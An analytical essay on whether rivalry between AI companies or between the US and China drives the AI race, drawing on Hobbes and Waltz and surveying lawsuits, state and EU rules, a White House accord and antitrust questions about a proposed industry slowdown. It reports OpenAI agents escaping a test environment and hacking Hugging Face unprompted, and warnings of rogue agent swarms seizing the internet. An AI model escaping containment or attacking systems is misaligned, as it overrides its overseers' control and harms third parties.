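# AI companies under domestic law and states without a common power: which rivalry drives the AI race

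## Common power, anarchy and the levels at which AI developers compete

"The AI race" usually refers to two rivalries. The companies that train the most capable AI models compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The United States and China, where most of those companies have their headquarters, compete for the wealth and military strength that both governments expect from AI. Politicians and journalists often conflate the two, treating a company's fear of losing customers as if it were the same as a government's fear of losing a war.

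Rival companies and rival states are in different legal positions, though. OpenAI can sue Anthropic in an American court, and officials will enforce the judgment. The United States can bring China before the International Court of Justice only if China consents, and the body that can enforce the court's judgments is the United Nations Security Council, where both countries have a veto. This difference affects efforts to make AI developers more careful. If American companies hurry because of one another, an American law could slow them all down, but if they hurry because of China, it would bind only one side.

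The leading American AI companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk started years after he helped to found OpenAI. The leading Chinese companies include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and younger firms such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Several of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. No higher authority governs both countries. The American companies answer to Congress, the president, the courts and the governments of the states where they operate, while the Chinese companies answer to the party-state, which is the government together with the Communist Party that directs it.

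### What a common power supplies

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gives the classic account of life without a "common power", his term for an authority strong enough to make everyone under it keep the peace and their agreements. Later readers call life without such a power the state of nature.

Hobbes's answer, in chapter 13, is that people can come to fight without being wicked. He names three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes people attack for gain; "diffidence", by which he meant distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. Distrust is the most important of these in his argument. People are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining with others, so they hope for the same things and each has grounds to expect an attack. When nobody protects them, their most reasonable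 precaution is "anticipation", which means mastering others before others can master them. A few people also enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" then have to expand as well, because they cannot survive by only defending themselves. An AI developer that would rather go slowly but thinks it can't reasons in a very similar way, with capability in place of conquest.

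Two parties can both want an agreement that would get them out of this situation, and both gain from it, yet still have good reason not to rely on it. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that it is rational for people to give up their freedom to do anything they like, provided that others give up theirs too. Someone who did so alone would "expose himself to prey". He adds that promises have no strength of their own and hold only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture". In chapter 17 he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

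Of the rights that Hobbes gives the sovereign in chapter 18, a company depends most on two. The sovereign makes the rules of property, so that each subject knows "what goods he may enjoy" without interference from the others, and the sovereign settles disputes. Without a judge, everyone recovers the right to protect himself by his own strength, which for Hobbes is a return to the condition of war. Security of property also makes long projects worth starting. Hobbes writes that there is no industry in the state of nature "because the fruit thereof is uncertain", and a data centre full of specialised chips is an especially expensive investment to risk. American AI companies can compete on their present scale partly because none of them expects a competitor to seize its data centres.

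Law does not make AI companies trusting. Hobbes pointed out that people lock their chests at home even though they know there are laws and armed officers, and AI companies likewise guard their models' parameters. Domestic and international rivalry differ in what happens after a theft. An American engineer who takes a model's parameters to another American company risks prosecution and a lawsuit, while a spy who takes them to a foreign government may be rewarded.

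Hobbes extended the argument to states. In chapter 13 he wrote that kings and other sovereigns are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and "continual spies upon their neighbours". He called this a posture of war, and by war he meant any time when people know that others are willing to fight, much as bad weather includes days when rain only threatens. Scholars of international relations call the same condition international anarchy, meaning that there is no government above states, not that there is disorder.

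Hobbes immediately qualifies his comparison of sovereigns to gladiators. Because sovereigns in that posture protect the industry of their subjects, he says, the misery of individuals without a government does not follow. So even on his account, one can't simply apply conclusions about people in the state of nature to states, and later critics have disputed how much anarchy explains at all. Likewise, AI companies compete in a fairly orderly way under the protection of governments that arm against each other.

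### Companies as subjects

In Hobbes's scheme a company is a subject. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he classifies organised groups, which he calls "systems", by whether they answer to a higher authority. Only commonwealths, his word for states, are independent. Every other body that has a representative is subordinate to a sovereign, who limits what it may do through its charter and the general law. The sovereign's judges decide disputes between such a body and one of its members, because the body is the member's "fellow subject". In chapter 21, Hobbes says a subject may also sue the sovereign over a debt or land if the sovereign's claim rests on an existing law, but not if the sovereign acts on sovereign power alone.

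The companies Hobbes knew were associations of merchants with exclusive rights to trade with some foreign country. He noticed that each held a double monopoly, as the only buyer and the only seller. This hurts people at home, who get less for what they make and pay more for imports, while abroad it hurts only foreigners. So he thought such companies would be very profitable for a commonwealth if the merchants formed one body in foreign markets but stayed "at liberty at home" to buy and sell at whatever price they could get. A government that wants its AI companies to compete fiercely with each other and to win together against another country's companies has the same two aims. They conflict more in AI than in the wool trade, because the same model serves both markets.

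Hobbes is less friendly to corporations in chapter 29, on what weakens or dissolves a commonwealth. He compares the "great number of corporations" to "many lesser Commonwealths in the bowels of a greater", like worms in a man's entrails. He objects to how many there are, while the excessive size that worries him in the same sentence is that of a town that can raise and pay for a great army "out of its own circuit". A little earlier he describes a different disease, in which monopolies gather too much of the public treasure into the hands of one or a few private men. One reason associations troubled him so much, according to Jessen's *The State of the Company*, is that their structure closely resembles the commonwealth's, so he had to spell out that they rank below it.

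Hobbes's worry about the great number of corporations, which he compared to worms, fits leading AI companies rather badly because there are only a handful of them. His other two worries fit better. A leading AI company may collect something like a monopolist's wealth, and if its models become useful enough for war or for attacks on computer networks, it will hold something like the town's army. The company is subordinate under Hobbes's definition, but no definition settles whether a particular government can make it obey.

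### Three places to look for a cause

Hobbes explains why rivals without a common power distrust each other. To ask where the cause of a conflict lies, students of world politics usually start from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. In *Man, the State and War*, Waltz (1959) sorted explanations of war by whether they put the main cause in human beings, in the internal make-up of states, or in the system of states. He called these "images", though most people call them "levels". He had first called them "levels of analysis" himself, but recalls in the preface to the 2001 edition that his wife talked him out of it, because people who think in levels easily suppose that they may choose whichever one they like.

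Explanations of war at the level of individuals point to human nature. Waltz quotes Milton on the perverseness of human folly and finds the same conviction in Augustine, Luther and Spinoza. Explanations at the level of the state point to a country's kind of government or economy, as in the belief that democracies don't fight each other. Explanations at the level of the system point to anarchy. Waltz thought of the system as "the framework of state action", within which the character of leaders and governments affects what states do. In his account, states balance against one another's power because they all live under anarchy, even if none of them is malicious. He kept this view in a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, where he remarked that scholars had typically inferred outcomes from the attributes of the actors who produced them.

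Waltz's scheme has no level for companies. Seen from the system of states, an AI company belongs to the make-up of its country, alongside parties and armies, and its chief executive belongs with the individuals. Inside the country, however, the company is a competitor in its own right, and the market is a system too, with the large difference that this system has a government. The company is a part in one picture and a player in the other. (The political scientist Robert Putnam joined the two pictures from the government's side with his two-level game, in which a government bargains abroad and must also win acceptance of the result at home.)

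OpenAI's rivalry with DeepSeek fits neither case exactly, because each company has a different sovereign. The American government can keep DeepSeek's products out of American offices, but it cannot order DeepSeek to spend longer testing its next model in Hangzhou. Hobbes described the same limit when he wrote about a colony's assembly, which could fine its members inside the colony but had "no jurisdiction nor authority elsewhere". So two companies in different countries can compete commercially for the same customers in a third country while no common power governs their two states.

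### Anarchy, silent law and rivalry by rule

An executive who says "if we slow down, somebody else will get there first" could be describing any of three situations, which feel much the same from inside the company.

The United States and China are in a state of anarchy, meaning that there is no common power over them. Hobbes thought that leagues between states were lawful and "profitable for the time they last", but that they last only until one party has good cause to distrust the other. He also thought that people whose government is too weak to protect them may rely on their own strength, just as people with no government may.

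Under silent law, a common power exists but has made no rule on the matter. "In cases where the sovereign has prescribed no rule", Hobbes wrote in chapter 21, subjects may act or refrain as they see fit. In his example, an English landowner could use force to throw out people who had wrongly taken his land, until a statute ended that liberty. A developer has the same kind of liberty when it may release a model after as much or as little testing as it likes. It and its competitors may watch each other as gladiators do, but a legislature that could change their situation already exists.

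Under rivalry by rule, a common power's own rules make the parties compete or keep them from stopping. Governments do this on purpose when they invite rival bids for a contract or forbid competitors to fix prices. Hobbes has an early version of the prohibition in chapter 22, where he says that leagues of subjects "savour of unlawful design" because people who can get their rights from the sovereign have no need to band together. He was thinking of sedition, not prices, but in both cases an agreement that is prudent between two states looks suspicious between two subjects of the same state. If two AI companies agreed to delay their next models, the law might treat the agreement as a conspiracy, depending on the details of antitrust law.

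It is important to distinguish these cases because they call for different remedies. Silent law can be fixed with a statute, and rivalry by rule with an exemption or an amendment. Anarchy requires either a new authority or an agreement that the parties can police themselves, and both are much harder to get. Someone who mistakes silent law for anarchy will conclude that nothing can be done, even though a legislature could act soon. The opposite mistake leads to a law that binds only some of the competitors.

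The situations can also influence one another. A legislature may decline to regulate AI companies because its members fear falling behind a foreign rival. The companies then compete without a rule because of the anarchy between states. Someone who looked only at the companies would miss this cause, even with Hobbes's or Waltz's categories.

### What racing is, and what it means to drive it

Racing means developing or releasing AI with less caution than a developer would choose if it had no rival close behind. A company that hurries because its founders hope to cure diseases, or because its investors want revenue, is not racing if it would hurry just as much without rivals. Even a slow and careful company is racing if it would be slower and more careful without them. How close a rival is depends on the lead, which is the time the rival would need to reach the front-runner's present capability.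 Waltz observed that the closer the competition between states, the more they care about doing better than each other and the less about simply doing well. A shrinking lead probably has a similar effect on companies.

Hobbes traced quarrels to gain, distrust and glory, which suggests that companies and states may race for different reasons. A common power removes much of the reason for distrust between companies, since competitors cannot lawfully destroy each other, so gain and glory are the main motives left. States have no common power above them, so they still distrust each other and face the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. But a developer may also fear that a less careful domestic competitor will build something dangerous, and a court can do little about that fear unless a law forbids building it.

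Rivalry at one level, between companies or between states, drives the race to the extent that removing only that rivalry would restore the caution lost to racing. Suppose an American developer chooses how many months to test a model before release. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Rivals close behind | Months of testing |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12 |
| Chinese only | 9 |
| American only | 5 |
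| Both | 4 |

With both kinds of rival present, racing shortens the developer's testing by eight months, to four. If the Chinese rivals disappeared, the developer would test for five months, a gain of one. If the American rivals disappeared, it would test for nine, a gain of five. In this example, the rivalry between American companies drives the racing. The two gains total six months rather than eight because the developer would regain the other two only if both kinds of rival disappeared.

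The question of which rivalry drives the race might also have no good answer. Suppose either kind of rival alone was enough to cut testing from eight months to four. Then removing only the Chinese rivals or only the American ones would change nothing, but removing both would restore the full eight months. People on each side of the argument could truthfully say that removing the rivals the other side blames wouldn't help.

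Anarchy may also be only a permissive cause of war, a condition that lets other causes operate, rather than an actual cause. An essay on the website E-International Relations raises this possibility about Waltz's thesis that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them", and the same doubt applies to the AI race. Washington and Beijing have never had a common power above them, so its absence cannot explain why a developer tested less this year than last. The explanation has to be something that changed, such as a competitor's release, a shorter lead or pressure from a government. Researchers cannot observe how American companies would behave without Chinese competition, but they can check whether those companies cut their testing when a domestic competitor releases a strong model, and whether they do the same when the model comes from China.

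## What domestic law takes out of the rivalry between AI companies, and what it leaves

American AI companies take many of their disputes to court. Elon Musk and his company xAI, now owned by SpaceX and called SpaceX Super Intelligence, have sued OpenAI over allegedly stolen secrets, its origins as a charity and its place on the iPhone. Musk's side lost two of these cases in 2026, and each time it appealed or promised to appeal.

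### Theft and hiring

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It claimed that eight former employees had taken source code for its chatbot Grok and other confidential material when they left for OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Federal law gives the owner of a trade secret a lot to ask for. A judge can forbid the rival to use the secret, award damages and, in unusual cases, send officers to seize the stolen copy before the rival has heard of the suit.

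xAI got none of this. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026 and the second on 15 June, this time "with prejudice", which means that xAI cannot file it again. The central figure was Xuechen Li, an engineer who, xAI said, had given away secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to do it, and that asking a candidate about earlier work doesn't count as inducement, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing. In July it appealed against Lin's ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records.

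The ruling still allows much know-how to pass legally from one company to another. Engineers who change companies may use the experience they gained at the old one, though they may not take its files, and California courts generally won't enforce a contract that forbids an employee to join a competitor. Such hiring probably shortens the leading company's lead. So the law that removes theft from the rivalry also helps keep the companies close enough to race.

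xAI could make OpenAI answer an accusation of theft in court, under laws that neither company had written. The United States can indict a foreign spy, but it has no court that can make China delete a copied model, and no inspectors it can send to check that China has deleted it.

### Promises and the shape of a company

Musk's other defeat was in a lawsuit against OpenAI over a promise. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He later accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its partner Microsoft of "stealing a charity" by building a business on it. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

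On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The deadlines had run out in 2021 and 2022, depending on the claim, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* sets out. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk asked the next day for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once. Months later the judge had not granted it and he had filed no notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. His remaining claims, mostly about competition, and OpenAI's counterclaims are still before the court and a mediator. (A Texas judge has also set a jury trial for 15 March 2027 in his companies' antitrust suit against OpenAI, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports.)

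Public officials had more effect on OpenAI's structure than Musk did. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object when it reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a for-profit company. Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the nonprofit may halt the release of a model.

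These conditions come closer than anything else in American law to ordering a leading developer to put caution ahead of profit. But they bind only OpenAI, and OpenAI's own committee judges what is safe. Competition was also part of the reason for the reorganisation. OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the company had to restructure to keep up in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). No official has the kind of authority over states that those attorneys general have over OpenAI, so China can reorganise its AI industry as it likes without outside approval.

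### Suits on behalf of the public

Competitors usually go to court to protect their own business, but states and private groups have done so to make developers more careful, and some have asked judges to stop development altogether.

Florida was the first state to file a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman, in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is, and says the chatbot has given information to school shooters and guidance on self-harm to young people. On 28 September he asked the court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI, while the case goes on, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The judge had not ruled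 by mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

All nine states have sued the same company, OpenAI. If Florida won its injunction, OpenAI would slow down while Google, Anthropic and Meta carried on. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made a similar point when he asked for policies that cover the whole industry. He also said that OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models. That may have been the best answer to Uthmeier's request, but it is hard to tell from it how much of the pause was due to the lawsuit.

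Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The plaintiffs are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and they argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They rely on California's unfair competition law, Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which lets courts stop business practices that break other laws or offend public policy. One of the policies they cite is the state's rule against public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community's health or comfort, such as smoke from a factory. They also cite a California law that stops a developer from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

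*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a court order forbidding each defendant to develop or deploy any system more capable than its own most capable current model. If a judge applied this limit company by company, it would also preserve the companies' current ranking, because the others could not catch up with the leader.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Since 2004, California has let private parties sue under Section 17200 only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, and most people have lost neither to a danger that has not yet come about. A judge would also have to measure capability, which the companies themselves dispute. Families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 have a more ordinary claim, since they have already suffered the harm. But OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss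 those suits too, arguing partly that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without waiting for an injured customer. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that it will compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The evidence it obtains may be the most valuable result of any of these proceedings, because Ferguson can demand the companies' test results, whereas a government that wants to know how carefully another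 government's developers test their models has to persuade, spy or guess.

### Why a law-abiding company can still hurry

Courts work well when a plaintiff has lost something and the defendant can pay for it. A disaster caused by an advanced model might fall mostly on people who had never dealt with its developer, and no developer could compensate them all. According to Athrappully, Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite such a catastrophe.

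An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for racing. Suppose six more months of testing would remove a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected benefit of the testing is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion in court, so the testing can save it at most $10 billion in expected damages.

If close rivals would take $20 billion of business from the company during those six months, it will release now. If it had no close rivals, waiting might cost it only $5 billion, and it would test first. In this example, the threat of lawsuits is enough to make the company careful only when it has no close rivals. A rule that made every company wait would bring the cost of waiting back down towards $5 billion, because customers would have nowhere else to go except to foreign developers the rule didn't cover.

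Real companies will not know the 1% or the $10 trillion, and a chief executive who expects to die in the disaster has a reason for caution that the calculation leaves out. But lawsuits alone can't close the gap between the damage a company can cause and the damage it can pay for.

### Rules about caution

A legislature could close the gap by requiring a level of testing. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, as Baker Botts notes, and an executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty state standards. Some of the administration's reasons concern China. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have gone ahead with their own measures anyway, including SB 315 in Illinois.

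California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This lets an official enforce a company's promise to the public, which is roughly what Hobbes thought promises needed. But the company writes the promise itself, so a developer with a lax plan complies by following it, and a developer that worries about penalties has a reason to promise less. The penalty is also small compared with the billions of dollars that a few months' delay might cost.

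The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required a level of caution, though a vague one, by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

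California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, offered AI developers a defence against some injury suits if a private body approved by the state certified that their precautions were good enough. But certifiers that depend on developers for business may compete by being easy to satisfy.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a last resort, it can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

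OpenAI and DeepSeek are both subject to this law when they sell in Europe, so in that market they are under a common power. The Commission can make a company choose between testing its models more and leaving the European market, but it has no such power outside Europe.

### A government that asks

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checking: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the audits and sees that the company fixes any problems found.

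The Accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It followed a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report to him within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Ferguson is one of three vice chairs, and the defence secretary is a member. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that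 the Force has no durable strategy backed by the authority of Congress.

At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the Accord's signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the January deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it said, but they don't determine how good the standards must be or what a company should do if the auditor finds that a model is unsafe and a competitor is about to release a better one.

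The Accord may have more force than it appears to, because the FTC has long treated a company that breaks a public promise to its customers as deceiving them. Ferguson could try the same argument against a signatory that falsely claims to have an outside auditor. The argument would be harder to make about a promise as loose as the Accord's, whose clarity some commentators have already questioned.

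### Is a silent sovereign an absent one?

The lawsuits suggest that American AI companies are mostly not in a state of nature with one another when it comes to property and force. Musk and Altman plainly loathe each other, but they take their disputes to court.

The attack of July 2026 is an awkward case for domestic law. Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Both companies were under the same government, and OpenAI said that no human had directed the attack. Hobbes expected punishment to keep the peace because people fear it. An AI agent may not fear prosecution, so the law has to work through the people who build and test it. California tries to do this by banning the "AI did it by itself" defence, which gives developers a reason to prevent an attack but doesn't ensure that they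 know how to.

A more general objection concerns the danger that the companies fear in each other. If Anthropic believed that a competitor was about to train something catastrophic, no official would have to intervene unless the competitor was breaking one of the few existing rules. According to this objection, when a sovereign has made no rule against a danger, companies face that danger as if there were no sovereign, so a developer has the same reason as a person in Hobbes's state of nature to get ahead before someone worse does.

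OpenAI's response to a lawsuit gives this objection some support. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state until OpenAI could show that it had proper safety measures. According to the plaintiff's essay, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Today Headline), OpenAI answered that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. If courts accept that argument while the president prefers self-policing and Congress doesn't act, no branch of the federal government protects anyone from this danger.

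A government that has not yet regulated AI companies still can, and the companies know it. The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic show that the American government will use its power against an AI company when it cares enough. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Six rival companies sent representatives to discuss a document that binds none of them, which is hard to explain unless they expected something worse if they stayed away. Some of them even say they want to be regulated. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter rules, pointing to their own voluntary pauses. Unlike the companies, Washington and Beijing do not have to plan for AI laws from a world legislature.

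This reply is right about the difference between silence and anarchy, but it assumes that companies will become more careful when they expect a rule, and they might hurry instead. The nonprofits want to cap each company at its most capable current model. A company that thought a judge might grant this would have a good reason to finish its next model first. Any law that spares models already on the market creates the same incentive. Expecting a rule makes a company careful if the rule will judge past conduct or if good conduct might make the rule unnecessary, but it makes a company hurry if the rule will lock in whatever position each has reached.

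The expectation also has to be believable. Florida's request for a temporary order was still unanswered after six weeks, and the Force's report is not due until about the start of February 2027. That is quick for a government, but a developer may release a new model in the meantime. The Accord's deadlines will give the companies some evidence of how seriously to take the government. If a signatory has no auditor by the new year and faces no consequences, the other five will have less reason to pay for a strict one.

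## Antitrust law and agreements between AI companies to slow down

AI companies could promise one another to slow down without waiting for a rule. In September 2026 the heads of several American companies came close to doing so in public, and within a week four of their customers had sued. They sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust law, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

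### What section 1 forbids

A plaintiff first has to show an agreement. If Anthropic decides alone to hold back a model for six months, section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if OpenAI sees Anthropic waiting and independently decides to wait too. But an agreement doesn't have to be signed or even explicit. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found an agreement among film distributors who had all received the same letter proposing restrictions on cinemas, knew that the others had received it, and went along with the proposal.

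It is often hard to tell whether competitors are agreeing or only watching each other. Buyers of DRAM, the working memory in computers, accuse Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of cutting production together. The companies say each decided on its own, and in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an earlier cut. In the new suit, the companies quoted a line about competitors who watch each other like hawks. Judge Noël Wise replied that the allegations were more like "hawks flying in formation" and let the suit go ahead on 14 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026).

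The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably, and courts have two ways of deciding whether it does. They condemn some kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without examining their effects, such as price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up a market and limiting output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the benefits to competition with the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its analysis of agreements to slow AI, expects the choice between these methods to decide the outcome.

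An agreement between AI companies to slow down looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Buyers lose the improvements that each company would have made to keep them from switching to a competitor. The companies save the money they would have spent on those improvements, so they profit as a cartel would, even if their only motive is fear of a disaster.

Courts have been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the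 city raised their fees. The Court held that the boycott was illegal per se, although better pay might have led to better defences.

The companies would do better to argue that any delay was an "ancillary" restraint, one that serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. If two developers build a safety test together, they may need to hold their models back until the test is ready, and a court would weigh that delay under the rule of reason. This argument is much weaker if the pause is the main point of the deal, as the French technology site Clubic points out.

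The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some further protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government of the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, not the triple damages antitrust law normally allows. The Act could protect AI companies that jointly study how to keep agents from escaping. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it probably wouldn't cover a promise by each company to reduce the size of the models it trains on its own.

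### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two main reasons for slowing down. The first was that companies were using AI to build better AI, which shortened the time between generations of models and left safety research behind. The second was that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he also warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

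Amodei wanted companies to spend enough time aligning and testing each of their most capable models before releasing it or using it to train the next. He was not asking for a moratorium. Holland & Knight describes three steps in his plan.

First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, would check that a company was following its safety procedures and report incidents as they happened. Amodei compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. The step raises little antitrust difficulty because a company can take it without consulting its competitors.

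The second step is coordination between companies in democratic countries. They might agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain rate would have to pass certain alignment tests before its developer went further. The companies might also limit the computing power they use in training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote mentioned government mediation or "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

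The third step would bring in undemocratic governments too, and use inspections to check that everyone complied. Amodei thought this step would be the hardest. He also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily answered that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

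Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Such a waiver would let companies discuss a limit on training, but it might not let them adopt one. But AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

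Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Amodei's call the same day. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also joined, according to the customers who later sued. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

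Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix how their models behave, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This is a good argument about dangers to the customer, but customers may still buy a model that endangers other people.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for northern California on 18 September. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, listed as SpaceXAI.

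The plaintiffs allege that four competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly, so subscribers got less for their money. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction. They accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

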